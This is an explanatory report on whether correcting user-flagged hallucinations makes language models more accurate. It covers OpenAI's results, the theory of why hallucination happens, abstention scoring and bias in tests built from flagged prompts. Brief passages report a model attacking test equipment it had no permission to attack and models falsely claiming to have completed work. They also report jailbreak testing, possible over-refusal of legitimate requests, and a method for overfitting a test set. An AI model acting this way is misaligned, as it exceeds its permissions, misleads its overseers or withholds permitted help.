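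OpenAI applies the same approach to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it should refuse. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, makes a change and tests again. It later reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra. The closest equivalent for hallucinations is OpenAI's check on whether a new model repeats the specific error a user flagged.

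### OpenAI's results on flagged conversations

OpenAI reported results on flagged ChatGPT conversations for several releases in 2026. The GPT-5.5 Instant figure comes from press coverage, and the other results in the table come from OpenAI's system cards. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% on difficult conversations that users had flagged. The "over 50%" in the title refers to a separate set of medical, legal and financial prompts.

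| Model tested | Compared with | Reasoning setting | Unit | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Instant models | Claim | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | Several | Answer | Slightly fewer errors; significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Probably the lowest | Claim and answer | Error rates about 60% lower |
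| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Probably the lowest | Claim and answer | Error rates about 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Several; largest gains at very low settings | Answer | Substantially fewer errors; significantly fewer repeats |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Several; largest gains at very low settings | Answer | Substantially fewer errors; fewer repeats |

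The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. For the August release, OpenAI says it ran all its safety tests at the lowest setting users receive, but it does not say explicitly that this included the hallucination tests.

OpenAI does not say whether the models under test could search the web in July, August or September, though the model that graded the August answers could. This matters because a new model might find Johanne Tveit's birthday in an online parish register. The user would then get a correct answer, but the model may be just as likely as before to invent a date when it cannot search.

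OpenAI reported on flagged cases again in October, in two documents. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to those two models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, advertises a significant step up in factuality. A secondary report gives a drop in errors from 53.6% to 16.7% for Terra, a 69% reduction. Those figures may count either answers with any error or only repeats of the flagged error, so they are not comparable with the results in the table.

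GPT-5.6 Sol's measured improvement depends a lot on the comparison. In July it made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, but in August an updated version had an error rate about 60% below that of GPT-5.5 Instant. Some of the difference may come from the update. Some probably comes from the weaker baseline, since GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.5 on other tests, scoring 38.4 against 51.8 on HealthBench Professional. Multiplying the successive reductions together to get a total for the year would also be a mistake. OpenAI warns that scores from its content tests are generally not comparable across system cards, because it keeps changing the data and graders, and the same caution is sensible here.

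The size of an improvement can also depend on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. OpenAI's 2025 chart of ordinary ChatGPT use, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows both measures for GPT-4o and its successor, gpt-5-main. The share of wrong claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, a reduction of 26%. The share of answers with at least one major false claim fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, a reduction of 44%. The newer model's answers also contained fewer correct claims on average, 5.9 instead of 6.8.

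Shorter answers can reduce the second measure even if no individual claim becomes more reliable. If an answer contains *n* claims, and each is wrong with probability *q* independently of the others, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 5%, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing an error, and one with 11 claims has a 43% chance. Cutting the number of claims by 45% therefore reduces the share of answers containing an error by a third.

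OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol's answers on HealthBench were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's by about that much. If its answers to flagged prompts shrank by a similar amount, shorter answers could explain a good part of the improvement OpenAI describes. This objection hardly affects GPT-6 Astra, whose answers on HealthBench were as long as its predecessor's. It also barely weakens the August result. van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for shorter answers, but on HealthBench they were only about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. In the example above, that would reduce the answer-level error rate by about an eighth, far less than 60%.

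In the August test, OpenAI also tested the models on prompts chosen to represent fact-heavy ChatGPT use, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rate fell by roughly 60% on both of these sets and on the flagged prompts. Luna's fell by roughly 30% on the flagged and fact-heavy prompts, and by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions. The fall was not noticeably larger on the flagged prompts than on the others, as one would expect if OpenAI had merely taught the models to avoid the flagged errors, so these results are better evidence of a broad improvement than the flagged score alone.

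But it does not show that the reports caused the improvement. A better base model or more use of search could have lowered all three rates. The sets also share a grader and an owner, and OpenAI chose all three to be difficult, so the result needs to be checked on independent benchmarks.

### Failures that later models no longer show

Researchers outside the companies also report failures, usually in papers. Queen and Zou (2026) reran 50 published findings about language models on 20 models. By their count, 44% of the findings had expired and another 34% had weakened. Fabricated citations, which made up 55% of the references from GPT-3.5, had become rare. Hallucinations in niche subjects had weakened but remained.

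Supporters can fairly cite this as a record of published problems going away. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson describes the companies as "producing models that respond to observed problems". But Queen and Zou compared old models with new ones that differed in almost every way. The newer models typically have more pretraining data, more training in reasoning, and tools such as web search. Search alone could remove most fabricated citations, because a model that can look up a paper is less likely to invent one.

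*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Most of the improvement between the two models therefore happened before the paper came out, so the paper can't have caused it. Less formal reports might have, since people had complained about invented references from ChatGPT's first months and OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on conversations that users had flagged, but these figures can't confirm that.

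Delays of this kind are normal. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the model tested was a median of 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested a model at least a year old. By the time such a paper describes a failure, the developer may have released several newer models, some without that failure. Preprints, which researchers post before formal publication, appeared sooner, at a median of 226 days in 2024, but a developer could still release a new model in that time.

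A stronger test would compare reported failures with similar unreported ones. Suppose a researcher found 200 false answers from an old model, published a random half and kept the rest private. If later models corrected 80% of the published errors and 50% of the private ones, the gap would be evidence that publication mattered. If they corrected 80% of both, general progress would be enough to explain the improvement. Queen and Zou cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they reran only published findings.

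### Collecting failures on purpose

Some experiments have directly tested the effect of training on failures. Before 2023, most of them used adversarial data collection, in which people try to write questions that a model gets wrong. Researchers then train on those questions and, in some studies, repeat the process with the improved model.

There is good reason to expect training on reported failures to work, because it concentrates the changes where the model is wrong. When a model chooses among fixed answers, the usual training loss on an example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This loss pushes up that answer's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is therefore 90 times as large when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% as when it gives it 99% (0.90 against 0.01). For the same reason, a report with an incorrect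 "correction" can do more damage than a mislabelled easy question.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Over three rounds, people wrote statements that fooled progressively stronger models, producing more than 160,000 training examples. Training on these examples improved results on several separate stress tests, such as those involving negation and numbers, without reducing accuracy on older standard tests. Even so, a model trained on all three rounds answered 73.8% of the first round's test questions correctly but only 44.4% of the third's, while guessing would have scored about 33%.

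Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a fairer comparison. They randomly assigned workers to write either questions meant to fool a model (adversarial questions) or ordinary ones, and trained models on each set. The models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on varied tests from other sources. This is a serious problem for the case for training on reports, because a developer that tested only on new adversarial questions would have concluded that the method worked.

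More rounds may help. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected 20 rounds of examples for a small set of passages. Models trained on these made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of weaknesses that 20 rounds expose, compared with one or two. The result is more encouraging for a company that receives a steady supply of varied reports than for one that trains once on last month's complaints.

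All three studies used models that picked a label or extracted an answer from a text. None tested whether a chatbot answering without a source text invents fewer facts. The workers were also trying to cause errors, whereas most users encounter them by accident, so user reports may better reflect ordinary use.

### Training on failures described in papers

Pu, Zhao and Yin (2026), in *PAPER2LLM++*, offer a more recent test of the idea. They took 30 papers that describe failures of language models and tried to turn each one into training data for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their procedure has four main steps:

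1. A larger model reads the paper and extracts what fails, what triggers the failure, and any explanation or remedy that the paper gives.
2. The researchers use 30% of the paper's test questions to check whether the small model still has the problem. If it doesn't, they leave the model alone.
3. Another model writes new training examples from the extracted description, without seeing any of the test questions.
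4. The researchers make a small trial update with each kind of example. They keep an update only if it reduces the new failure without doing much harm to earlier repairs or to general ability.

For instance, one of the papers reports that models overlook a condition added to a mathematics problem. Training data for this failure might include a question asking how many pencils are in six boxes of 12 (72), and the same question with three pencils removed from each box (54). Training on both teaches the model that the added condition should change the answer. Other examples reword the condition without changing the answer.

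Pu and colleagues then tested the model on the remaining 70% of each paper's questions. When they started fresh for each paper, scores rose for 24 of the 30 papers. The average gain across all 30 was 8.6 points out of 100, and general ability fell by 0.3 points.

They also gave the models all 30 papers in sequence, which is closer to a developer's situation. In this test, they measured retention, the share of each gain that survives later training. If a score rises from 50 to 60 and ends at 58, retention is 80% and forgetting is two points. The table compares their method with two existing methods that they adapted to learn from the same papers.

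| Model and method | Gain (points) | Retention | Forgetting (points) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PAPER2LLM++ | 7.1 | 83.7% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama, RLEdit | 7.9 | 65.2% | 4.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama, StableEdit | 5.7 | 78.1% | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen, PAPER2LLM++ | 7.5 | 85.0% | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, RLEdit | 6.7 | 71.1% | 4.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen, StableEdit | 6.9 | 80.2% | 2.7 | −0.7 |

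On Llama, RLEdit learned slightly more from each paper than PAPER2LLM++ but lost about a third of what it had gained. PAPER2LLM++ retained more, which supports the argument for regression tests, because it keeps up to 50 questions from each earlier failure and reruns them before accepting a new update. The tests are only part of the reason, since it also mixes examples from earlier repairs into later training. The gain from each additional paper fell from about 12 points early in the sequence to about five near the end, but it stayed positive.

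The experiment is good evidence that training on a description of a failure can improve answers to unseen questions, but it is much weaker evidence about hallucination. Only four of the 30 papers concern knowledge and factuality. The largest gains came from papers on mathematics, following instructions and using supplied text, where a few examples can demonstrate a general rule. Pu and colleagues found that failures involving retrieval or planning were much harder to repair, and answering a question about Tveit's birthday requires retrieval if the model never learned the date. The held-out questions come from the tests that the researchers used to detect the failures, so the gains may be smaller on other tests of the same skill. A 32-billion-parameter model also wrote the training examples for models about a quarter of its size, so some of the benefit may come from imitating a stronger model.

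### Evidence from jailbreaks and cheating

OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra provides some relevant evidence, since half the prompts came from an attacker held out of training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's low score is expected because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra's score is more informative because, even if it refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it must have refused at least 94.6% of those from the unfamiliar one to reach 97.3% overall.

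OpenAI also built a test from an incident without training on copies of it. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. After some of its difficult exercises played a central part in a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI hid a second piece of text in the equipment that ran the exercises, which the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this equipment in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra made none. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during Astra's training, but says it built no training exercises to target this test or recreate the incident. This corresponds to situation (b) in the Tveit example, where the company uses the case only as a test.

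These results show that a fix can work well beyond the cases used to make it when one rule covers them all, such as refusing dangerous requests or staying within the assigned task. The nearest equivalent for hallucinations would be learning to abstain when unsure, but a model might then abstain too often. OpenAI says some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may similarly reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

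## The case that correcting known errors leaves most hallucinations in place

A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests from examples because the examples have something in common. People's birthdays follow no such pattern, so training a model on Johanne Tveit's correct date of birth doesn't help it answer questions about anyone else's. If a large share of hallucinations concern facts like this, a company can train on every report it receives and still leave most hallucinations in place.

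Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to sorting photographs. Given millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to label new ones reliably. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, even the most advanced program would keep making mistakes, because a picture of a pet doesn't show what day it was born.

Most of the theory behind this argument comes from Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They study hallucination in general, not user reports, but their results suggest which reported errors a company can hope to fix as a group and which it can only fix one at a time.

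### Arbitrary facts and calibration

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model that has learned how numbers work can confirm a systematic fact, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, without having seen it before. If the training data doesn't mention an arbitrary fact, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, the model has no rule from which to derive it.

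Their result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other forecasts. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to language models. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a given probability also occur in real text with that probability, on average.

Suppose that one sentence in every million in real text gives Tveit's birthday, always correctly, and that the model has read many sentences giving other people's birthdays but none giving hers. It has no basis for preferring any day of the year, so a calibrated model gives each of the 365 possible sentences a probability of one in 365 million. Together, these sentences come up once in a million, as they do in real text. But 364 of the 365 are false, so even a perfectly calibrated model is almost always wrong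 when it states her birthday.

Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. It rewards a model for giving high probability to text that actually occurs, so if scaling some of its probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training tends to make that change. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and later training made the match worse. This supports the theory only indirectly, because choosing among four options is much simpler than writing a biography.

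### The lower bound

To estimate how many facts a model has never seen, Kalai and Vempala use a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the pretraining data contains 10 million mentions of dates of birth, and 2 million of these concern people whose date of birth appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of someone whose date of birth is not yet in the data is 2 million out of 10 million, or 20%. Each of those 2 million mentions would be new to the data if it were removed and put back, so about a fifth of mentions are new when they arrive. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people, which matters because famous people are mentioned many times.

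Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. In the example, the share seen once is 20%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the second term is zero. A century contains about 36,500 possible dates of birth, only one of which is right for each person, so the third term is 300 ÷ 36,500, or 0.8 percentage points. With 10 million documents, the last term is 0.2 points. At least 19% of the dates of birth that the model generates will be false.

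The result assumes that the training data contains no false statements, each document states at most one fact, and the world does not change. Real conditions are less favourable, so one would expect more errors in practice. The bound also applies only where falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. Dates of birth meet this last condition only roughly, since training data that includes Tveit building a bridge in 1905 rules out most birth years.

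The bound also becomes useless if there are too few possible falsehoods. For a birthday without the year, there are only 364 wrong answers for each right one, and the third term grows to 82 percentage points, more than the 20 it is subtracted from. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper fixes this with a version that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. If 20% of mentions are again of birthdays seen once and the model is calibrated, the minimum error rate is about 15% with 10 million birthday mentions and about 19% with a billion.

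Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simple word-prediction models and in larger language models that learned from examples in their prompts. They varied miscalibration by giving some training samples extra weight while keeping the share of facts seen once the same. Their results support the theory.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that goes beyond its training data. The 2023 bound had left open the possibility that enough data would, because under its weakest assumptions the bound loses its force as the training data grows. Das and Srivastava consider how often a model makes statements that are absent from its training data. If the data is all true, a model that only repeats it cannot hallucinate. Once the model goes beyond it, hallucination follows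 with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated.

The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. In a hypothetical example from Kalai and Vempala, if half of all online posts about people's lunches contain facts that appear nowhere else, a calibrated model should get about half of its claims about lunches wrong. Capital cities appear so often that the bound gives no reason to expect errors about them, and models rarely make any. Authors, publishers and indexes all repeat references to books and articles, so Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2023 that there was no statistical reason why models had to invent references, although models were notorious for doing so. Queen and Zou found that invented references have since become rare, which fits that conclusion. The bound gives no reason to expect the same improvement for obscure birthdays, which are seldom repeated.

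### What a thousand corrections change

In the example, the dates of birth missing from the data account for 20% of mentions. Suppose they belong to 5 million people, that users ask about each equally often, and that the model gets them all wrong. A company confirms 1,000 reports about these people and trains the next model on the correct dates. On the 1,000 reported cases, the error rate falls from 100% to zero. On all questions about dates of birth, it falls from 20% to 19.996%. To reach 10%, the company would need 2.5 million confirmed corrections.

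Users ask about some people much more than others, and errors about those people are more likely to be reported. If the 1,000 corrected people accounted for 5% of the questions about the whole group, the overall rate would fall to 19%. That improvement is 250 times the one in the first calculation, which is a good reason to correct errors about the most asked-about people first. But 95% of the errors would remain, and each further batch of corrections would cover people whom fewer users ask about.

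Learning theory gives conditions under which success on a sample carries over to new cases. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) applies a standard result that the true hallucination rate is at most the rate on *n* sample prompts plus a margin of roughly √(*C*/*n*), where *C* measures the model's complexity. If *C* were 10, a sample of 1,000 would give a margin of 10 percentage points. For a model with billions of adjustable numbers, *C* may itself be in the billions, and the same sample would give a margin far above 100%, too wide to rule out any hallucination rate. The result also requires a sample that represents the questions of interest, which user reports do not provide. A perfect score on corrected reports therefore carries no theoretical guarantee for other questions.

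### Judging an answer and producing one

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind, by linking the task of producing an answer to that of judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen falsehoods, and the task is to label each one as valid or invalid. Any pretrained model can take this test. The researchers count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which they set at one divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

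error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration.

A model that has never seen Tveit's birthday gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid, including the right one. True statements make up half the test, so the model gets half of it wrong. With no miscalibration, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model picks a date at random, it is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

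Researchers have spent decades studying why programs misjudge things, and their explanations also apply to hallucination. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model may also be poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because language models read text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data and make mistakes on questions unlike any they have seen. Because the causes differ, two reports that look the same to a reviewer, each with a wrong answer and a right one, can differ greatly in how well their corrections generalise.

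### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Companies train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues accept that this helps. They argue that so much hallucination survives because of how developers grade models. Tests that count only correct answers favour guessing, and developers choose training data and methods partly by how models score on these tests.

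They checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair answer that contains hallucinations or factual errors. "I don't know" would probably get only 3 or 4, the score for an answer that doesn't help the user solve the problem.

Adding one more hallucination test would not change this much. Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with a model's habit of opening its answers with "Certainly". A single test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests, whereas abstaining lowers its scores on nearly all of them. A set of flagged prompts is another hallucination test. If a company tracks its score on that set but chooses between models mainly by accuracy, the set may have little influence on whether the next model guesses.

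The strength of this argument about incentives depends on how much weight companies give to accuracy scores, and outsiders can't observe that weight. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA even though this lowered its accuracy, so a company can clearly resist the incentive.

### Scoring with a stated threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to score answers accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

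*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. For *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, as in the scoring rule suggested earlier for Tveit's birthday. For *t* = 0.75 it is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.)

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 40. One model, the guesser, answers everything and on average gets 64 right and 36 wrong. The other, the abstainer, leaves those 40 questions blank. The table shows their scores under both rules, along with those of the two OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results appeared earlier.

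| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score for accuracy only | Score with *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser (invented) | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |
| Abstainer (invented) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold reverses the order within both pairs. It also puts both real models below one that never answers, though the comparison is a little unfair because the real models answered without information about the penalty.

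Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) did tell models the scoring rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by always abstaining.

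The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered every model's accuracy, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every model's average score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. This is good evidence that the choice of scoring rule can decide whether a developer adopts a fix. It is weaker evidence for stating the rule in the question, because the fix also raised all four models' scores when the 1-point penalty was unstated. Kalai and colleagues report that the fix helped even with no penalty once they stated the rule, but for that case they used a different procedure, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

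Results with stated thresholds can also depend on wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told several models to abstain when their confidence fell below a given level. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings of the instruction, and the model abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of them at a threshold of 100%. A low abstention rate may mean that the model misjudges its own knowledge, or only that it didn't understand the instruction. Users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so good behaviour on such tests might not carry over to ordinary conversations.

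### Replies to the argument

The lower bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining, which developers can change before release. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The system escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated in the sense defined above. Writers seldom state in real text that they don't know when somebody was born, so a model that often does this no longer matches real text.

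Some researchers argue that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) contends that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline rate, which poor grading then raises. Gumaan cites a proof that no computable model can give the right answer to every question in an unlimited domain. This seems correct, but it does not settle whether hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer a question it can't solve instead of giving a false answer, though this makes it somewhat less useful.

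A system can also look facts up, and the search tool that finds Tveit's parish register would also work for millions of other people. For obscure published facts, search is far more efficient than training on corrections. But Kalai and colleagues point out that searches sometimes fail, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards guessing.

Many reported errors do share a cause. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling the word out. A report of a miscounted letter can prompt a company to make this kind of fix, just as the rock-eating advice led Google to change how it handled nonsensical questions. The argument from arbitrary facts doesn't apply to such errors. How much the argument matters in practice depends on what fraction of real hallucinations concern arbitrary facts, which the theory doesn't provide.

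### Correcting facts or training the decision to answer

Training on Tveit's correct date adds one fact to the model, whereas training the model to abstain when it lacks a fact changes how it decides whether to answer factual questions on any subject, including engineers, footballers and tax rules.

Evidence suggests that a model's decision whether to answer is at least partly separate from what it knows. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions without stating a scoring rule, it abstained on 63.2% of them and answered 16.0% correctly. When they told it that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly. The one-sentence instruction changed whether the model answered most of the questions without teaching it any new facts. Most of the extra answers were wrong.

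The theory therefore predicts that if a company trains a model on the correct birthdays of 500 of 1,000 little-known engineers, the model should do better on those 500 and no better on the rest. Experiments on corrected facts can check this. If the company instead trains the model to abstain on whichever of the 500 birthdays it doesn't know, and to keep answering the ones it does, errors about the other 500 engineers should fall as well, and errors on unrelated subjects might too.

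The second half of the prediction is less certain. It requires the model to have some internal sign of its own uncertainty that works in much the same way across subjects. Without one, the model could learn only that questions about engineers call for "I don't know". The reports also consist entirely of wrong answers, so a company would need to add questions that the model already gets right to teach it when to answer.

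## The case that tests built from past failures overstate progress

After training a model on corrected facts or training it to abstain, a company can test whether the training worked by rerunning the prompts that users flagged. Critics of such tests accept that models have improved, but argue that flagged prompts exaggerate the improvement and can even show a large one where there was none. This can happen because of how the prompts were chosen, because the same set was used to pick among many versions of a model, or because the model was trained on material that resembles the test. The arithmetic behind these effects is undisputed, but the evidence on their size in practice is mixed.

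### Two equally good models

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 prompts. Each gives a false answer 80% of the time on its 100 weak prompts and 2% of the time on the other 900. No prompt is weak for both models. On average, each model makes 100 × 0.8 + 900 × 0.02 = 98 errors per run, an error rate of 9.8%, so they are equally accurate.

A is the older model. The company runs it once, collects every prompt it got wrong, and gives those prompts to both models.

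| Type of prompt | Number in the flagged set | Errors by A when rerun | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak for A | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 80 × 0.8 = 64 | 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 |
| Weak for B | 100 × 0.02 = 2 | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Weak for neither | 800 × 0.02 = 16 | 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 | 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 |
| Total | 98 | 64.36, or 66% | 3.52, or 4% |

The company could truthfully announce that B makes about 95% fewer errors than A on flagged prompts. But users who switched from A to B would get as many false answers as before, just on different subjects. If the company had collected B's failures instead, B would have scored 66% and A 4%.

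A's result is also misleading. It got all 98 prompts wrong in the first run but only 66% of them wrong in the second, though the model hadn't changed. Some of the original errors were due to chance and didn't recur, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. A company that compared B's new answers with A's stored ones would compare B's 4% error rate with 100% for A. Rerunning the old model, as OpenAI does for its system cards, corrects for this effect, but not for the larger problem that most of the prompts are ones on which A is weak.

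The example is extreme because the two models share no weak prompts. Successive models from one company learn from much of the same data, so they probably have many weak prompts in common. If *m* of the 100 weak prompts are weak for both models, B makes about 3.52 + 0.61*m* errors on the 98 flagged prompts.

| Weak prompts in common | A's error rate | B's error rate | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
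| 0 | 66% | 4% | 95% |
| 50 | 66% | 35% | 47% |
| 80 | 66% | 53% | 19% |
| 100 | 66% | 66% | None |

Selection distorts the count of repeated errors even more than the count of all errors. A model that gives a new wrong date of birth for Johanne Tveit no longer repeats the flagged date, so repeats can fall merely because the new model makes different mistakes. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol improved more on repeats of flagged errors than on errors overall.

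OpenAI warns readers about tests of this kind. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it says of its tests for disallowed content that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic", meaning users' everyday conversations. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, it adds that it expects error rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than the true rates. Both warnings are about the level of the error rate. A reader who accepted them would know that A doesn't fail on 66% of ordinary prompts, but might still believe that B is better than A.

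OpenAI says its flagged conversations come from users of its "prior models" but does not name those models. If most came from models older than both of the ones it compares, selection would favour the newer model less, because the prompts would not have been chosen from either model's own failures. Some bias would remain if the older of the two shared more of the source models' weaknesses than the newer one did.

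A company can remove the bias by collecting failures from both models. In the example, a pooled set would contain 98 failures from each model, and each would fail on about 35% of it. The comparison would then be fair, but 35% is still far above the true rate of 9.8%.

To estimate the true rate, the company has to include prompts that nobody flagged. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on past ChatGPT conversations comes close, because it used a random sample from users who let the company use their data. OpenAI also reran GPT-5.5 on the sample. This mattered because the older model's rate of misbehaviour in the rerun differed from its rate in live use, by a factor of about 1.5 for a typical category. Between the two models' new answers, OpenAI found significant falls in concealed uncertainty and in false claims of having completed work. It reported no significant fall in fabricated facts, even though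 Sol repeated fewer of the errors that users had flagged. Fabricated facts were very rare in both sets of answers and hard for OpenAI's automatic judge to identify.

### Choosing among many versions

A company usually tests many versions of a new model and releases one of the best. Suppose it has ten versions, each with a true error rate of 20% on the kind of prompt that users flag, and a test of 500 such prompts. Chance moves each measured rate by about 1.8 points in either direction, so the lowest of the ten will be near 17% on average. If the company releases that version, it will report an improvement of almost three points that is due entirely to chance. The effect would be smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to miss the same prompts.

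This kind of luck grows slowly if the company fixes all its versions before it sees any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result: with *k* models and *n* test questions, the probability that any measured error rate is off by more than *ε* is at most

2*k* × e^(−2*ε*²*n*).

Setting this to 5% gives *ε* = √(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*). With 1,000 prompts, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one version, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. The margin is of order √(log *k* / *n*), so one test can compare thousands of versions as long as nobody changes a version in response to the scores.

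Developers do change their models in response to scores, and then this formula no longer applies. In the worst case the error is of order √(*k* / *n*), which grows much faster. An attack on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions illustrates how:

1. The attacker fills in 100 answer sheets at random, submits them all and learns each one's score.
2. If a sheet scored below 50%, the attacker reverses every answer on it. Each sheet is now slightly better than chance on this particular test.
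3. For each question, the attacker takes a majority vote among the 100 sheets and submits the result.

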